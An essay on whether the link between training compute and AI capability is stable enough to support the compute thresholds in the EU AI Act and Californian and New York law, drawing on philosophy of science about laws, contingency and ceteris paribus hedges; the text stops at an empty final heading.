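# How stable the link between compute and capability must be for a regulation to rest on it

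## Compute thresholds and the regularity behind them

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a legal rule applies to an AI model or the company that trains it. The European Union, California and New York have each enacted one, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025. Lawmakers use training computation as a stand-in for a model's potential to cause large harms, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack that no human supervises. Nobody can measure that potential before the model exists, but the developer knows in advance how much computation training will take, and since about 2010 the models trained with more computation have mostly been more capable.

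Compute as a stand-in for capability is only as reliable as the generalization that models trained with more compute are more capable (the compute-capability regularity). Philosophers of science have argued for decades about which generalizations deserve trust beyond the cases already observed. Their debate bears directly on laws that use compute thresholds, but applying it requires some background on what the compute figure counts and how lawmakers use it.

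### Training compute

An AI model of the kind these rules cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training uses data to adjust the parameters, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The EU's definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers usually use floating-point numbers to represent fractions and very large quantities.

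A FLOP is a unit of work, not of speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25, and ten thousand would need a year to reach the American figure of 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips would cost roughly $7 million to reach the European threshold and $70 million to reach the American one. They describe the hourly price they used as optimistic, and their estimates exclude staff and any computing beyond the main training run.

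Which phases of training count toward the compute total is partly a matter of choice. Developers begin with a long pre-training phase, in which a language model learns to predict text. They then adapt the model for use by fine-tuning it on selected examples or through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In the runs they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most 14%, excluding one small robotics model. But they report that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. European and American lawmakers chose to count the later phases too.

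### Scaling laws

The best-documented part of the regularity is a family of fitted curves that researchers call scaling laws. A language model learns by guessing the next fragment of a text, and its prediction error (the technical word is *loss*) measures how badly it guesses. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes on different amounts of data, plot the error against training compute and fit a curve. The curve usually has the form of a power law:

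$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the prediction error, *C* is the training compute, and *E* is the error that no amount of compute would remove. *A* and *α* are positive constants that researchers estimate from the data. The exponent *α* is small. If it were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error above *E* by about 11%. These diminishing returns are so regular that developers can forecast the error of a very large run from a set of small ones.

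The formula is less general than the word "law" suggests, because *A*, *E* and *α* are constant only for a given architecture, training method and kind of data. When researchers find a better method, a lower curve replaces the old one, and algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a method obtains from a given amount of training compute) goes up. The error also falls smoothly through 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, so the formula gives no reason to draw a line at any of them, and whoever sets a threshold has to choose it on other grounds.

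### Why regulators chose compute

Laws often use regulatory proxies, which are easily measured quantities that stand in for what lawmakers care about. For instance, the EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, because a platform's size is easier to establish than its potential for harm.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the most suitable proxy currently available for picking out AI models that deserve scrutiny. They say it roughly tracks risk and is easy to calculate. A developer knows the figure before release and can estimate it before training starts, because using tens of thousands of chips takes planning. An outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares start-ups and university labs. Compute is also hard to game.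 A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test, but cannot cut the compute, using the same methods, without making the model worse.

Only some of these advantages depend on a regular link between compute and capability. Compute would still be easy to count, known early, open to outside checks and proportional to spending if it had no connection with capability. The claim that compute tracks risk does depend on that link. So does the claim that compute is hard to game, because a developer who could get the same capability from less compute could stay below the threshold without losing any capability. Heim and Koessler call the correlation with capability and risk the most important feature of compute and perhaps the most controversial, and they accept that compute will become less useful to the extent that scaling laws stop holding. They expect any such change to be gradual.

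They therefore want a threshold to serve only as an initial filter, which regulators and companies would use to choose which models to study more closely. That closer study should then determine which safety measures the models need. The cruder the proxy, they argue, the less costly and more provisional the duties based on it should be. Direct tests of capability measure something closer to what lawmakers care about, but they are harder to run and come too late for a rule that must apply before training begins.

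### The rules and their numbers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models have "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Under the text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The other duties are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against theft and attack (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre).

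Companies and the Commission can both contest the result. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the argument fails, the classification stands. The Commission may designate a model that no one has notified or that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. After six months, the company can ask the Commission to reassess that designation if it has new reasons.

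The Commission can change the number without a new act of parliament. Article 51 directs it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art". In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The figure was still 10^25 in July.

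The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission can now demand access to a model, require measures against its risks, ask a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

The first US threshold, set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, was ten times higher, at 10^26. According to Heim and Koessler, the order required companies to tell the government about current and planned training runs, report how they protected a model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in state law.

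California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, uses training compute to determine which developers it covers. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law uses revenue as a second proxy, requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

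The Californian definition has no rebuttal or designation route, but the legislature provided for a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition so that it still picks out models at the frontier. The reviewers must consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler claim much the same virtues for compute. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until June 2026. The department can only recommend a change to the number, and the legislature decides whether to make it.

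Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act defines a frontier model almost exactly as California's law does. The December version required more than $100 million in computing costs as well as 10^26 operations, and it separately covered models derived from a frontier model by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's skill with a small fraction of the compute, so the distillation clause, which the legislature dropped, would have covered models that an operation count misses.

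Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will report on the law each year from 2028 and recommend any updates. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute records in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, but Cooley points out that those laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts.

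### From compute to risk

Three correlations link the compute thresholds in these laws to the harm that prompted them. More compute goes with lower prediction error, lower prediction error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who set out this chain, say that none of the correlations is perfect and conclude that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

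A scaling law uses compute to forecast a model's error in predicting the next fragment of text. It does not forecast the abilities that concern legislatures, such as whether the model can break into a hospital's computer network. Lower error has usually brought better performance on practical tasks, but the relationship is uneven. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, and in several of those cases still larger models reversed the decline. On other tasks, performance has seemed to jump suddenly. Part of the jump can be an effect of the test, because a test that gives credit only for exactly right answers will show no progress while a model gets closer to them, and then a sudden success.

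Risk is even further removed from compute than capability is, because it depends on the world as much as on the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse AI and are able to, whether a given system helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack or a failure. A more precise scaling law would not help predict these factors. A model with the same skills could be dangerous one year and tolerable five years later, after the software it can break into has been repaired.

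The link between compute and capability therefore has two steps, from compute to prediction error and from prediction error to capability, and only the first has a fitted curve. Even for that step, the statutes use a different measure of compute. The scaling laws on which Heim and Koessler draw relate performance to pre-training compute, while the EU, California and New York count cumulative compute. Heim and Koessler object to cumulative totals partly because they see no empirical basis for them. The lawmakers' choice is still easy to defend, given how much later training can add, and Erben and colleagues reported in 2025 that pre-training compute had already become a weaker guide to capability.

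European law also distinguishes capability from risk. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is highly capable. Under Article 52, a company can contest the classification by showing that its model presents no systemic risk even though it meets the capability condition. Evidence of weak performance could presumably support that argument, but the drafters evidently did not think that capability and risk always go together.

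### What a threshold asks of the regularity

A compute threshold can rest on a looser link between compute and capability than a forecast can. Predicting a model's score requires the right curve with the right constants, whereas a regulator with a threshold only sorts models into two groups. The regulator can fail to cover a model that the rule should catch (a missed model) or cover one that it should leave out (needless coverage). Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and it is no more capable than models others train with half as much. A forecast of its score would be too high, but a regulator with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still cover it, as intended. Errors come from models near the threshold and from models that reach unusual capability with little compute. How much error is tolerable depends on the duties, since needless coverage burdens a company far less when it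 must file a report than when it must keep a product off the market.

Which models a rule *should* catch depends on its aim. If the aim is absolute, lawmakers want to catch every model that can do a certain amount of damage, however many there are. If the aim is relative, they want to catch whichever models are the most capable at the time.

The European threshold leans towards the relative aim. In the European Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model has systemic risk if it is among the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact, and the Commission expects which models qualify to change. Erben and colleagues recommend a fully relative threshold that uses compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as algorithms improve.

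California's legislators wrote that legislation should "track the frontier" (quoted from AGORA's copy of the statute), but they defined catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as the risk of a single incident that kills or badly injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. That definition stays the same from year to year and applies whether or not the model responsible is still a leading one. The legislators acknowledged the gap in their findings, where they wrote that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

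Over time, the two aims call for opposite changes to the threshold. A threshold with an absolute aim should fall as methods improve, because a given dangerous skill then takes less compute. One with a relative aim should rise as developers spend more and the leaders' training runs grow. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in notable training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, developers whose largest runs are a tenth of the threshold today will reach it in about twenty months.

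The aims also depend on the compute-capability regularity in different ways. A relative aim requires only that, among models of the same period, those with more compute are mostly more capable. The level of capability that a given amount of compute produces can change by any amount, as long as someone keeps updating the threshold. For an absolute aim, that level must stay constant, or at least change in a way that regulators can track.

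How reliable must the link between compute and capability be before a legislature may write a threshold of 10^26 into a statute? The answer depends on which of two standards applies. Under the lawlike standard, a rule may rest only on a law of nature, which holds at all times and in all circumstances. The bounded-reliability standard is more lenient and requires only that the regularity hold well enough for a stated purpose, within a stated domain and period.

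## The case for requiring a genuine law

Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, lists four conditions that philosophers have traditionally required a law of nature to meet, and argues that together they are too strict. A law has empirical content, so it could have been false, unlike "all bachelors are unmarried". It is universal, covering all of space and time. It is true without exception. And it holds by natural necessity rather than by accident. Logically, a law has the form "for every *x*, if *x* is *P*, then *x* is *Q*", so a single *P* that is not *Q* refutes it.

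Natural necessity is the hardest of the four to define, and philosophers usually explain it with a pair of examples. Every solid sphere of gold is less than 100 metres across, and so is every solid sphere of enriched uranium. Both statements are probably true and will probably stay true. Nobody could assemble a uranium sphere that large, because a far smaller one would exceed the critical mass, at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Nothing in the nature of gold rules out a sphere of that size. On the strict view, the statement about uranium is a law (or follows from laws) and the one about gold is an accident.

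In Mitchell's other example, which is even more accidental, all the coins in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket are copper. A silver coin dropped into the pocket would not turn into copper. A law, by contrast, supports counterfactuals, meaning that it lets us infer what would have happened in cases that never arose. Mentioning a particular place is not what makes the statement about the coins an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* points out that the statement about gold is an accident even though it mentions no place, while Galileo's law of free fall, which gives the acceleration of falling bodies on Earth, mentions one and has a fair claim to be a law.

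### From a binding rule to a law of nature

The best argument for the lawlike standard has three premises:

1. A legal rule binds future cases.
2. A rule that uses a proxy for those cases therefore projects a regularity beyond the evidence for it.
3. Only laws are projectible, which is to say that only with a law do observed instances support expectations about unobserved ones.

It follows that a rule may rest on a regularity only if the regularity is a law.

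The first premise is hard to dispute, because California's threshold will apply to models that developers train in 2027 with methods nobody has yet devised. The second is nearly as secure, because a legislature that uses compute to find dangerous models is extending a pattern from past models to new ones. It would not need such a pattern if it only wanted to tax large computing bills.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which has a long history. Brandon (1997), in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, quotes Goodman's own illustration. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us reason to think that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think that the next man is. Brandon finds the same idea in John Stuart Mill, writing in 1843. Mill observed that a chemist who carefully examines one sample of a new substance convinces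 us about every sample, yet all the black crows anyone has ever seen would not outweigh one reliable witness who reported a grey one.

Mitchell (1997) recounts in *Pragmatic Laws* that natural necessity seemed to explain the contrast between laws and accidental patterns. If something in nature makes every *P* a *Q*, observed and unobserved cases share it, whereas if the pattern is an accident, they may have nothing relevant in common. This is a serious worry for AI. Perhaps larger training runs have produced better models since 2010 only because researchers happened on methods that work better at larger scale. In that case, even a long record would be weak evidence about the next method.

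Strictly, Goodman required a statement to be *lawlike*, meaning that it would be a law if it were true, so even a false statement can be lawlike. But a legislature also wants the regularity it relies on to be true, and a true lawlike statement is a law.

### Critics who come near this standard

Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print. Critics of compute thresholds use parts of it, and some of their statements, read strictly, imply the rest.

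The computer scientist Sara Hooker comes closest to requiring a genuine law in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Hooker's standard for a scientific justification is higher than a threshold needs, because it requires a forecast of how risk grows with compute and, ideally, a consensus on the scale at which particular dangers appear.

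Some of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that overtake large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But these comparisons are by parameter count, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use a lot of compute. They also compare newer models with older ones, so they are stronger evidence against a threshold with an absolute aim than against one with a relative aim.

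Other objections in the essay concern risk directly. Two models can use the same compute even if only one has had safety training. The US executive order of 2023 set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and within a year a model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. If Hooker is right about that model, the threshold covered it needlessly.

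Yet Hooker proposes regulating without waiting for a law of nature, using a threshold that adjusts every year to a percentile of the models released and an index that combines several measures of risk. Someone who thought that only such a law could support a rule would reject a moving threshold as well as a fixed one.

The other critique, a January 2025 draft titled *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), describes nearly every major rule on frontier AI as resting on one technical assumption, that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capability. Caputo saw signs that this was ceasing to be true. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. The world's stock of text might be about 300 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and leading models were already training on about 15 trillion. New "reasoning" systems were also gaining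 ability from computation done while answering, which a count of training operations can leave out.

Caputo concludes that heavy-handed rules do not work when they are based on technological assumptions that can later change. Taken literally, that would rule out basing a strict rule on anything less permanent than a genuine law. But Caputo also says that the existing approach would keep working if developers overcame the shortage of data and scaling resumed. That requires the pattern to continue, which even an accidental pattern can do. Caputo's proposals are also practical: more transparency, a search for new bottlenecks that regulators can watch, and enough staff for regulators to follow a less predictable industry.

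### Beatty's test: could it have been otherwise?

If a regulation could rest only on a genuine law, the regularity linking compute to capability would have to be one. The regularity has empirical content, but it has exceptions, since models trained with more compute have only mostly been more capable. Those exceptions don't necessarily disqualify it, because, as Brandon notes, one could easily amend the traditional conception of laws to include statistical ones. The harder test is whether this statistical regularity holds by necessity.

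In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, Beatty (1995) argues that biologists' generalizations fail the same test. Every generalization about living things, he argues, either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes a contingent outcome of evolution. He concludes that there are no laws of biology. Even Mendel's first law is contingent. It states that half of an organism's gametes (eggs or sperm) carry one member of a gene pair and half carry the other. But the way an organism forms gametes is itself a genetic trait, so evolution made the 50:50 ratio common and could make it rare.

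Beatty argues that such generalizations are contingent in a weaker and a stronger sense. *Weak contingency* means that the conditions favoring a common trait can change, so that the trait declines. Exceptions to Mendel's ratio already exist, because some genes get into more than half of the gametes. *Strong contingency* means that evolution can reach different results from the same starting point, even under the same pressures, because mutations are random and a problem often has several equally good solutions. Bergmann's rule, for instance, holds that warm-blooded animals are larger in colder climates, because a bigger body has less surface for its size and loses heat more slowly. Many populations break the rule because they evolved thicker fur or began burrowing instead.

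The compute-capability regularity is contingent in both senses. It depends on methods that keep improving with scale and on enough data to feed them, and either condition could change. Hooker doubts that any scaling prediction based on earlier designs would have held after 2012, when deep neural networks took over. Buying more training compute is also only one way to make a model more capable. A developer can also clean up the data, train on the outputs of a stronger model, or let the model compute for longer before it answers. These alternatives correspond to the burrows and thick fur in the biological analogy. Companies, unlike mutations, look for such substitutes on purpose, so if anything the analogy understates the problem.

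Two philosophers of biology, Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky, suggested a reply for Beatty's opponents. A generalization can be inapplicable without being false, so if we restate Mendel's law to cover only organisms in the right circumstances, the exceptions no longer count against it. Beatty replies that the law as biologists usually state it covers all sexual organisms, so the exceptions do refute it. A version limited to the circumstances that favour a 50:50 ratio would still have to rule out other solutions that work equally well. And if we keep adding conditions until the ratio follows by logic alone, the statement has no empirical content.

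Beatty allows that one could reach a real law by describing the whole chain of chemical reactions from a set of genes to a trait. But the closer the description comes to pure chemistry, the less it is a law of biology. Similarly, a complete description of one AI training run, down to the order of the data and the starting values of the parameters, would determine the result almost entirely, but a regulator could learn nothing from it about the next model. The regularity becomes more reliable as its conditions become narrower, while a compute threshold applies to general-purpose models regardless of how they were made.

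Beatty concedes that contingency comes in degrees and that his thesis may be too simple on this point. The genetic code, which nearly all life shares, probably began as an accident, but it now hardly ever changes, because a change would disrupt so many proteins at once. He says he does not know whether physics is free of contingency.

### Lange's test: a difference in kind

Lange (1999) argues in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood* that laws differ from accidents in kind, with no continuum between them. On his view, even if contingency comes in degrees, a law is not just a regularity that would survive a great many changes.

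In his example, President Clinton has a policy of putting only dimes in a certain pocket and never breaks it. "Everything in the pocket is a dime" is then true and fairly robust. If you had handed Clinton a quarter and asked him to put it there, he would have refused, though he might have made an exception for a cheque for an enormous campaign contribution.

Lange shows that an accident can hold in circumstances where a law would fail. If a body on Jupiter had accelerated last year with no force acting on it, and you had then offered Clinton the quarter, Newton's first law of motion would have been false, but the accidental truth that Clinton would refuse the quarter would still have held.

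Lange therefore looks at whole sets of truths instead of single ones. Take a set *S* of true statements that already includes everything that follows logically from its members. (He leaves out statements about which facts are laws, so as not to assume what he wants to explain.) Write *p* > *m* for "if *p* had been the case, *m* would have been the case". The set is stable when

$$p > m \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } S \text{ and every } p \text{ consistent with } S.$$

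Lange calls a set of truths stable if all its members would still have been true under any supposition that does not contradict them. The set of all logical truths is trivially stable, and so is the set of all truths, because no false supposition is consistent with it. Lange argues that the only other stable set consists of the laws and their consequences, although he leaves open whether the laws come in several grades, with one stable set inside another.

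Adding an accident to the laws makes the set unstable. Suppose the set contains the laws and the accidental truth that no match in a certain book ever lights. Someone's striking one of the matches is consistent with this set, since the laws do not entail that the matches are dry or that there is oxygen in the room. But the matches *are* dry and there *is* oxygen, so if someone had struck a match, it would have lit. A member of the set would then have been false, so the set is not stable. One could add the dryness and the oxygen to the set, but Lange has a general argument that no addition will work short of adding every truth. Any smaller set leaves out some accident *b*. Suppose that either *b* or the statement about the matches had been false. Stability would require that, in every context, the statement about the matches would still have been true and *b* would have been false, but there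 is no reason why *b* should always be the false one.

The regularity linking compute to capability fails in the same way as the one about the matches. We can ignore its exceptions, add it to the laws of physics, and then suppose that in 2020 someone had published a method that gave the same capability for a thousandth of the compute. This supposition is consistent with the regularity, because every developer might have switched to the method at once, or none might have. In practice, some small laboratories would have switched before their larger rivals and overtaken them. The regularity would then have failed, even though every law of physics still held.

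On Lange's account, the regularity is an accident, like the dimes. But someone who knew about Clinton's policy could still predict the next coin with confidence, and would also know what sort of offer might make that prediction wrong.

### Are only laws projectible?

Since the regularity is not a law by either test, compute thresholds depend on the third premise being false. There are good counterexamples to that premise, including one from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, that uses Goodman's own case against it. If you ask fifty of the hundred men in a room and all fifty are third sons, surely you should be at least somewhat more inclined to expect that the next man is one too, since it may be a meeting of third sons. With suitable background beliefs, almost any generalization can gain support from its instances.

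Evidence can make a generalization more probable without supporting predictions. If a fair coin lands heads on its first nine tosses, the chance that all ten tosses will be heads rises from about one in a thousand to one in two, but the chance of heads on the tenth toss is still one in two. A defender of compute thresholds needs more than a long run of this kind, in which each success only removes one chance of failure.

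Lange's second paper of that year, *Why Are the Laws of Nature So Important to Science?* (1999), separates several degrees of projection. If you pick a pear from a tree and find it ripe, you can reasonably expect the other pears on the tree to be ripe, because they have had the same weather. You can also say that if there had been a pear on the third branch, it would have been ripe too. But you can't conclude anything about a pear kept under very different conditions. Newton projected much further, taking each success of his gravity formula as evidence that it would hold at any distance there might have been between the Earth and the Moon. Lange thinks the old premise that only laws are projectible is mistaken, since the ripeness of the pears is an accident and still projectible. But he accepts that only a hypothesis we think may be a law can support projection as wide as Newton's.

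A compute threshold needs the kind of projection that works for pears. It has to cover the models that companies will train in the next few years, mostly with descendants of today's methods, not every model that physics permits. The more often lawmakers revise the threshold, the less far ahead it must project. If the legislature acts on California's yearly review, the threshold can rest on a much less stable regularity than a permanent number would need. The argument for the lawlike standard therefore uses "projectible" in two senses: able to be projected to the cases a rule will govern, and able to be projected without limit. Only a genuine law is projectible in the second sense, but a rule needs only the first, so the argument doesn't show that the rule needs a law.

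Brandon found the same slide in the traditional account of laws, which treated necessity, explanatory power and confirmation by a few instances as a package. He argues that contingent regularities can have all three within a limited range. He imagines biologists who study a plant population for three years and find that its environment varies in a way that favours sexual over asexual reproduction. If they have good reason to think these conditions have lasted for a hundred generations, they can explain why most of the population's seeds are sexual. They can also say that a plant there which produced only asexual seeds would be at a disadvantage, but they cannot say the same of other species in other places.

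Brandon's reply defends thresholds against the argument, but it commits lawmakers to continued observation, which they may find inconvenient. Only further observation can show how far a generalization extends, because nothing in its wording does. Physicists who have measured Planck's constant accurately need not measure it again, whereas biologists must keep measuring the strength of natural selection in each new population. Like the biologists, a legislature that relies on a contingent regularity must keep collecting evidence of where that regularity holds.

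A defender of the lawlike standard could argue that compute thresholds extend a contingent pattern to where it is most likely to fail, because they apply to models larger than almost any in the record. When Hooker wrote in 2024, no model in public use had reached the American threshold. This is a real difficulty, but requiring a law does little to solve it. It would help if developers or regulators made forecasts before each larger run and checked them afterwards. However accurate those forecasts were, the link between compute and capability would still fail the lawlike standard. The obvious alternatives, a platform's number of users and a company's revenue, would fail it too, because their links to harm are at least as accidental.

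The lawlike standard would also rule out relying on Mendel's law. Genetic counsellors use it to tell two carriers of a recessive disorder that each child has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease, and health services plan screening on the same basis. Under the standard they would have to stop, because the law's 50:50 ratio has exceptions and evolution could have produced a different one. That seems a good reason to reject the standard. Mitchell draws a broader lesson from the case and replaces the division between laws and accidents with a continuum. But the compute-capability regularity is less secure than Mendel's law. The 50:50 ratio rests on a mechanism far older than the human species, and geneticists know of particular genes that break it. The link between compute and capability has a record of about fifteen years, during which developers have repeatedly changed the methods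 that produce it.

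## What "other things being equal" leaves out

The claim that more training compute gives a more capable model has exceptions, so its defenders can hedge it with "other things being equal". Philosophers call a generalization hedged this way a ceteris paribus law, from the Latin for that phrase. Economists have used the phrase since the thirteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011). In 1890 Alfred Marshall wrote that an economist temporarily puts inconvenient causes "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus". For AI models, the hedge would have to set aside the training method, the data and all the work after pre-training, and rival companies differ in all of these.

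### Equal or absent

"Other things being equal" has two meanings. In a *comparative* law, the other factors can take almost any value, as long as they are the same in the cases compared. For example, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely, if we compare the same driver on the same road. In an *exclusive* law, disturbing factors have to be absent. *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, by Keil, mentions the generalization that if Tom wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator, he will go and get it, which holds only if Tom doesn't want something else more.

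Exclusive laws can be definite or indefinite. A *definite* law lists every condition that must be present or absent. For example, water boils at 100°C if it is pure and at sea-level pressure. "Birds can fly" is *indefinite* because nobody could list everything that stops a bird from flying.

"Other things being equal, more training compute gives a more capable model" is mainly a comparative law. It is plausible for one developer using one recipe, meaning the same architecture, training method, kind of data and later fine-tuning. People can test a comparative law without knowing what the other factors are. Randomized experiments assign subjects to groups by chance, so the groups are alike on average in everything except the factor under study. Researchers who fit scaling laws do something similar when they hold the recipe fixed and vary the compute. The law also has an indefinite, exclusive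 part, which assumes that the data does not run out and that nothing goes wrong during training.

Regulators rarely get to compare models that differ only in compute, because the models before them come from different developers and different years. Similarly, Lipton points out in *All Else Being Equal* that many laws hedged with "other things being equal" seem to have no instances. Planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, but no actual planet moves in an exact ellipse, because other planets pull on it. The think tank CERRE (2025) calls the European compute thresholds "unidimensional", and a regulator who measures only compute has to rely on "other things being equal" to cover every other difference between models.

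### A true law that sorts models wrongly

Suppose a single test measures capability from 0 to 100. Lawmakers want to cover every model that scores 60 or more, and they set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, train six models.

| Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, 2024 | 2 × 10^25 | 40 | No | Correct |
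| Alder, 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 50 | Yes | Needless coverage |
| Alder, 2026 | 2 × 10^25 | 52 | No | Correct |
| Alder, 2026 | 2 × 10^26 | 62 | Yes | Correct |
| Birch, 2026 | 5 × 10^25 | 64 | No | Missed model |
| Birch, 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 74 | Yes | Correct |

The comparative law holds here, since ten times the compute always adds ten points within each recipe, but the threshold still misclassifies two of the six models. Lowering it to 3 × 10^25 would catch Birch's smaller model but still needlessly cover Alder's larger 2024 model. No threshold can classify both correctly, because Alder's model used four times as much compute as Birch's smaller one and scored 14 points lower.

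A regulator with a relative aim would also have trouble. Birch made the two most capable models of 2026, but the two with the most compute are Birch's larger model and Alder's.

The scores in the table follow a simple formula. If *r* is what the recipe contributes and *C* is the training compute, the score is *r* + 10 log₁₀ *C*, and the difference between two models is

$$S_1 - S_2 = (r_1 - r_2) + 10\,\log_{10}\frac{C_1}{C_2}.$$

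The comparative law covers only cases where the first bracket is zero. When Birch's smaller model is compared with Alder's larger one from 2026, Alder's fourfold advantage in compute is worth 6 points and Birch's better recipe is worth 8, so Birch's model scores higher. A better recipe reverses the ranking whenever it is worth more than the other model's extra compute, so a regulator can rely on compute to rank models only when they are far apart in compute.

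Compute could also sort models well by capability if the comparative law were false. If extra compute did nothing for capability, but the companies with the best researchers always bought the most of it, the threshold would still pick out the right models, at least until someone had a motive to break the pattern. A regulator needs the claim that, across the whole population of models, those with more compute are mostly the more capable ones, whoever made them. Experiments on a single recipe support that claim only if differences between recipes are small compared with differences in compute.

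### False or empty

Philosophers have a more general complaint about hedged laws. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, puts it as a dilemma, which he finds behind the work of Carl Hempel: either the law is false, or it is empty. When the temperature of a metal bar of length *L*₀ changes by Δ*T*, its length changes by

$$\Delta L = k\,L_0\,\Delta T,$$

where *k* is a constant for that metal. As it stands, this is false, because someone may be hammering on one end of the bar. Adding "unless someone is hammering on it" does not help much. A rigid casing around the bar would also spoil the prediction, while gentle taps on a slippery surface would only push the bar along. A physicist might then fall back on "in the absence of other relevant factors". But unless we already know which factors are relevant, that only tells us that the equation holds when it holds.

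The same dilemma applies to the claim that models trained with more compute are more capable. Read strictly, the claim is false, since some models outperform others trained with more compute. A legislature can't use this version because it will sometimes be wrong, with no indication of when. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the claim impossible to refute, because its defenders can attribute any disappointing model to interference. A legislature can't use that version either, because it gives no reason to expect anything of the next model.

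Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that fundamental physics escapes the dilemma because laws such as Einstein's field equations need no hedge. They think other sciences face it as long as they use only their own vocabulary. An economist can't make the law of supply and demand exceptionless in economic terms, because earthquakes and outbreaks of mass irrationality also affect prices. A regulator who measures floating-point operations has even fewer terms to work with.

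Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) argue in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* that adding "ceteris paribus" to a good claim makes it untestable. Glymour replies in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses* that investigators can verify or refute at least some hedged claims "in the limit", meaning that they would eventually settle on the right answer but might never know that they had. That may be enough for science, but a legislature has to act by a set date, when investigators may not yet have reached the right answer.

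### Completing the hedge

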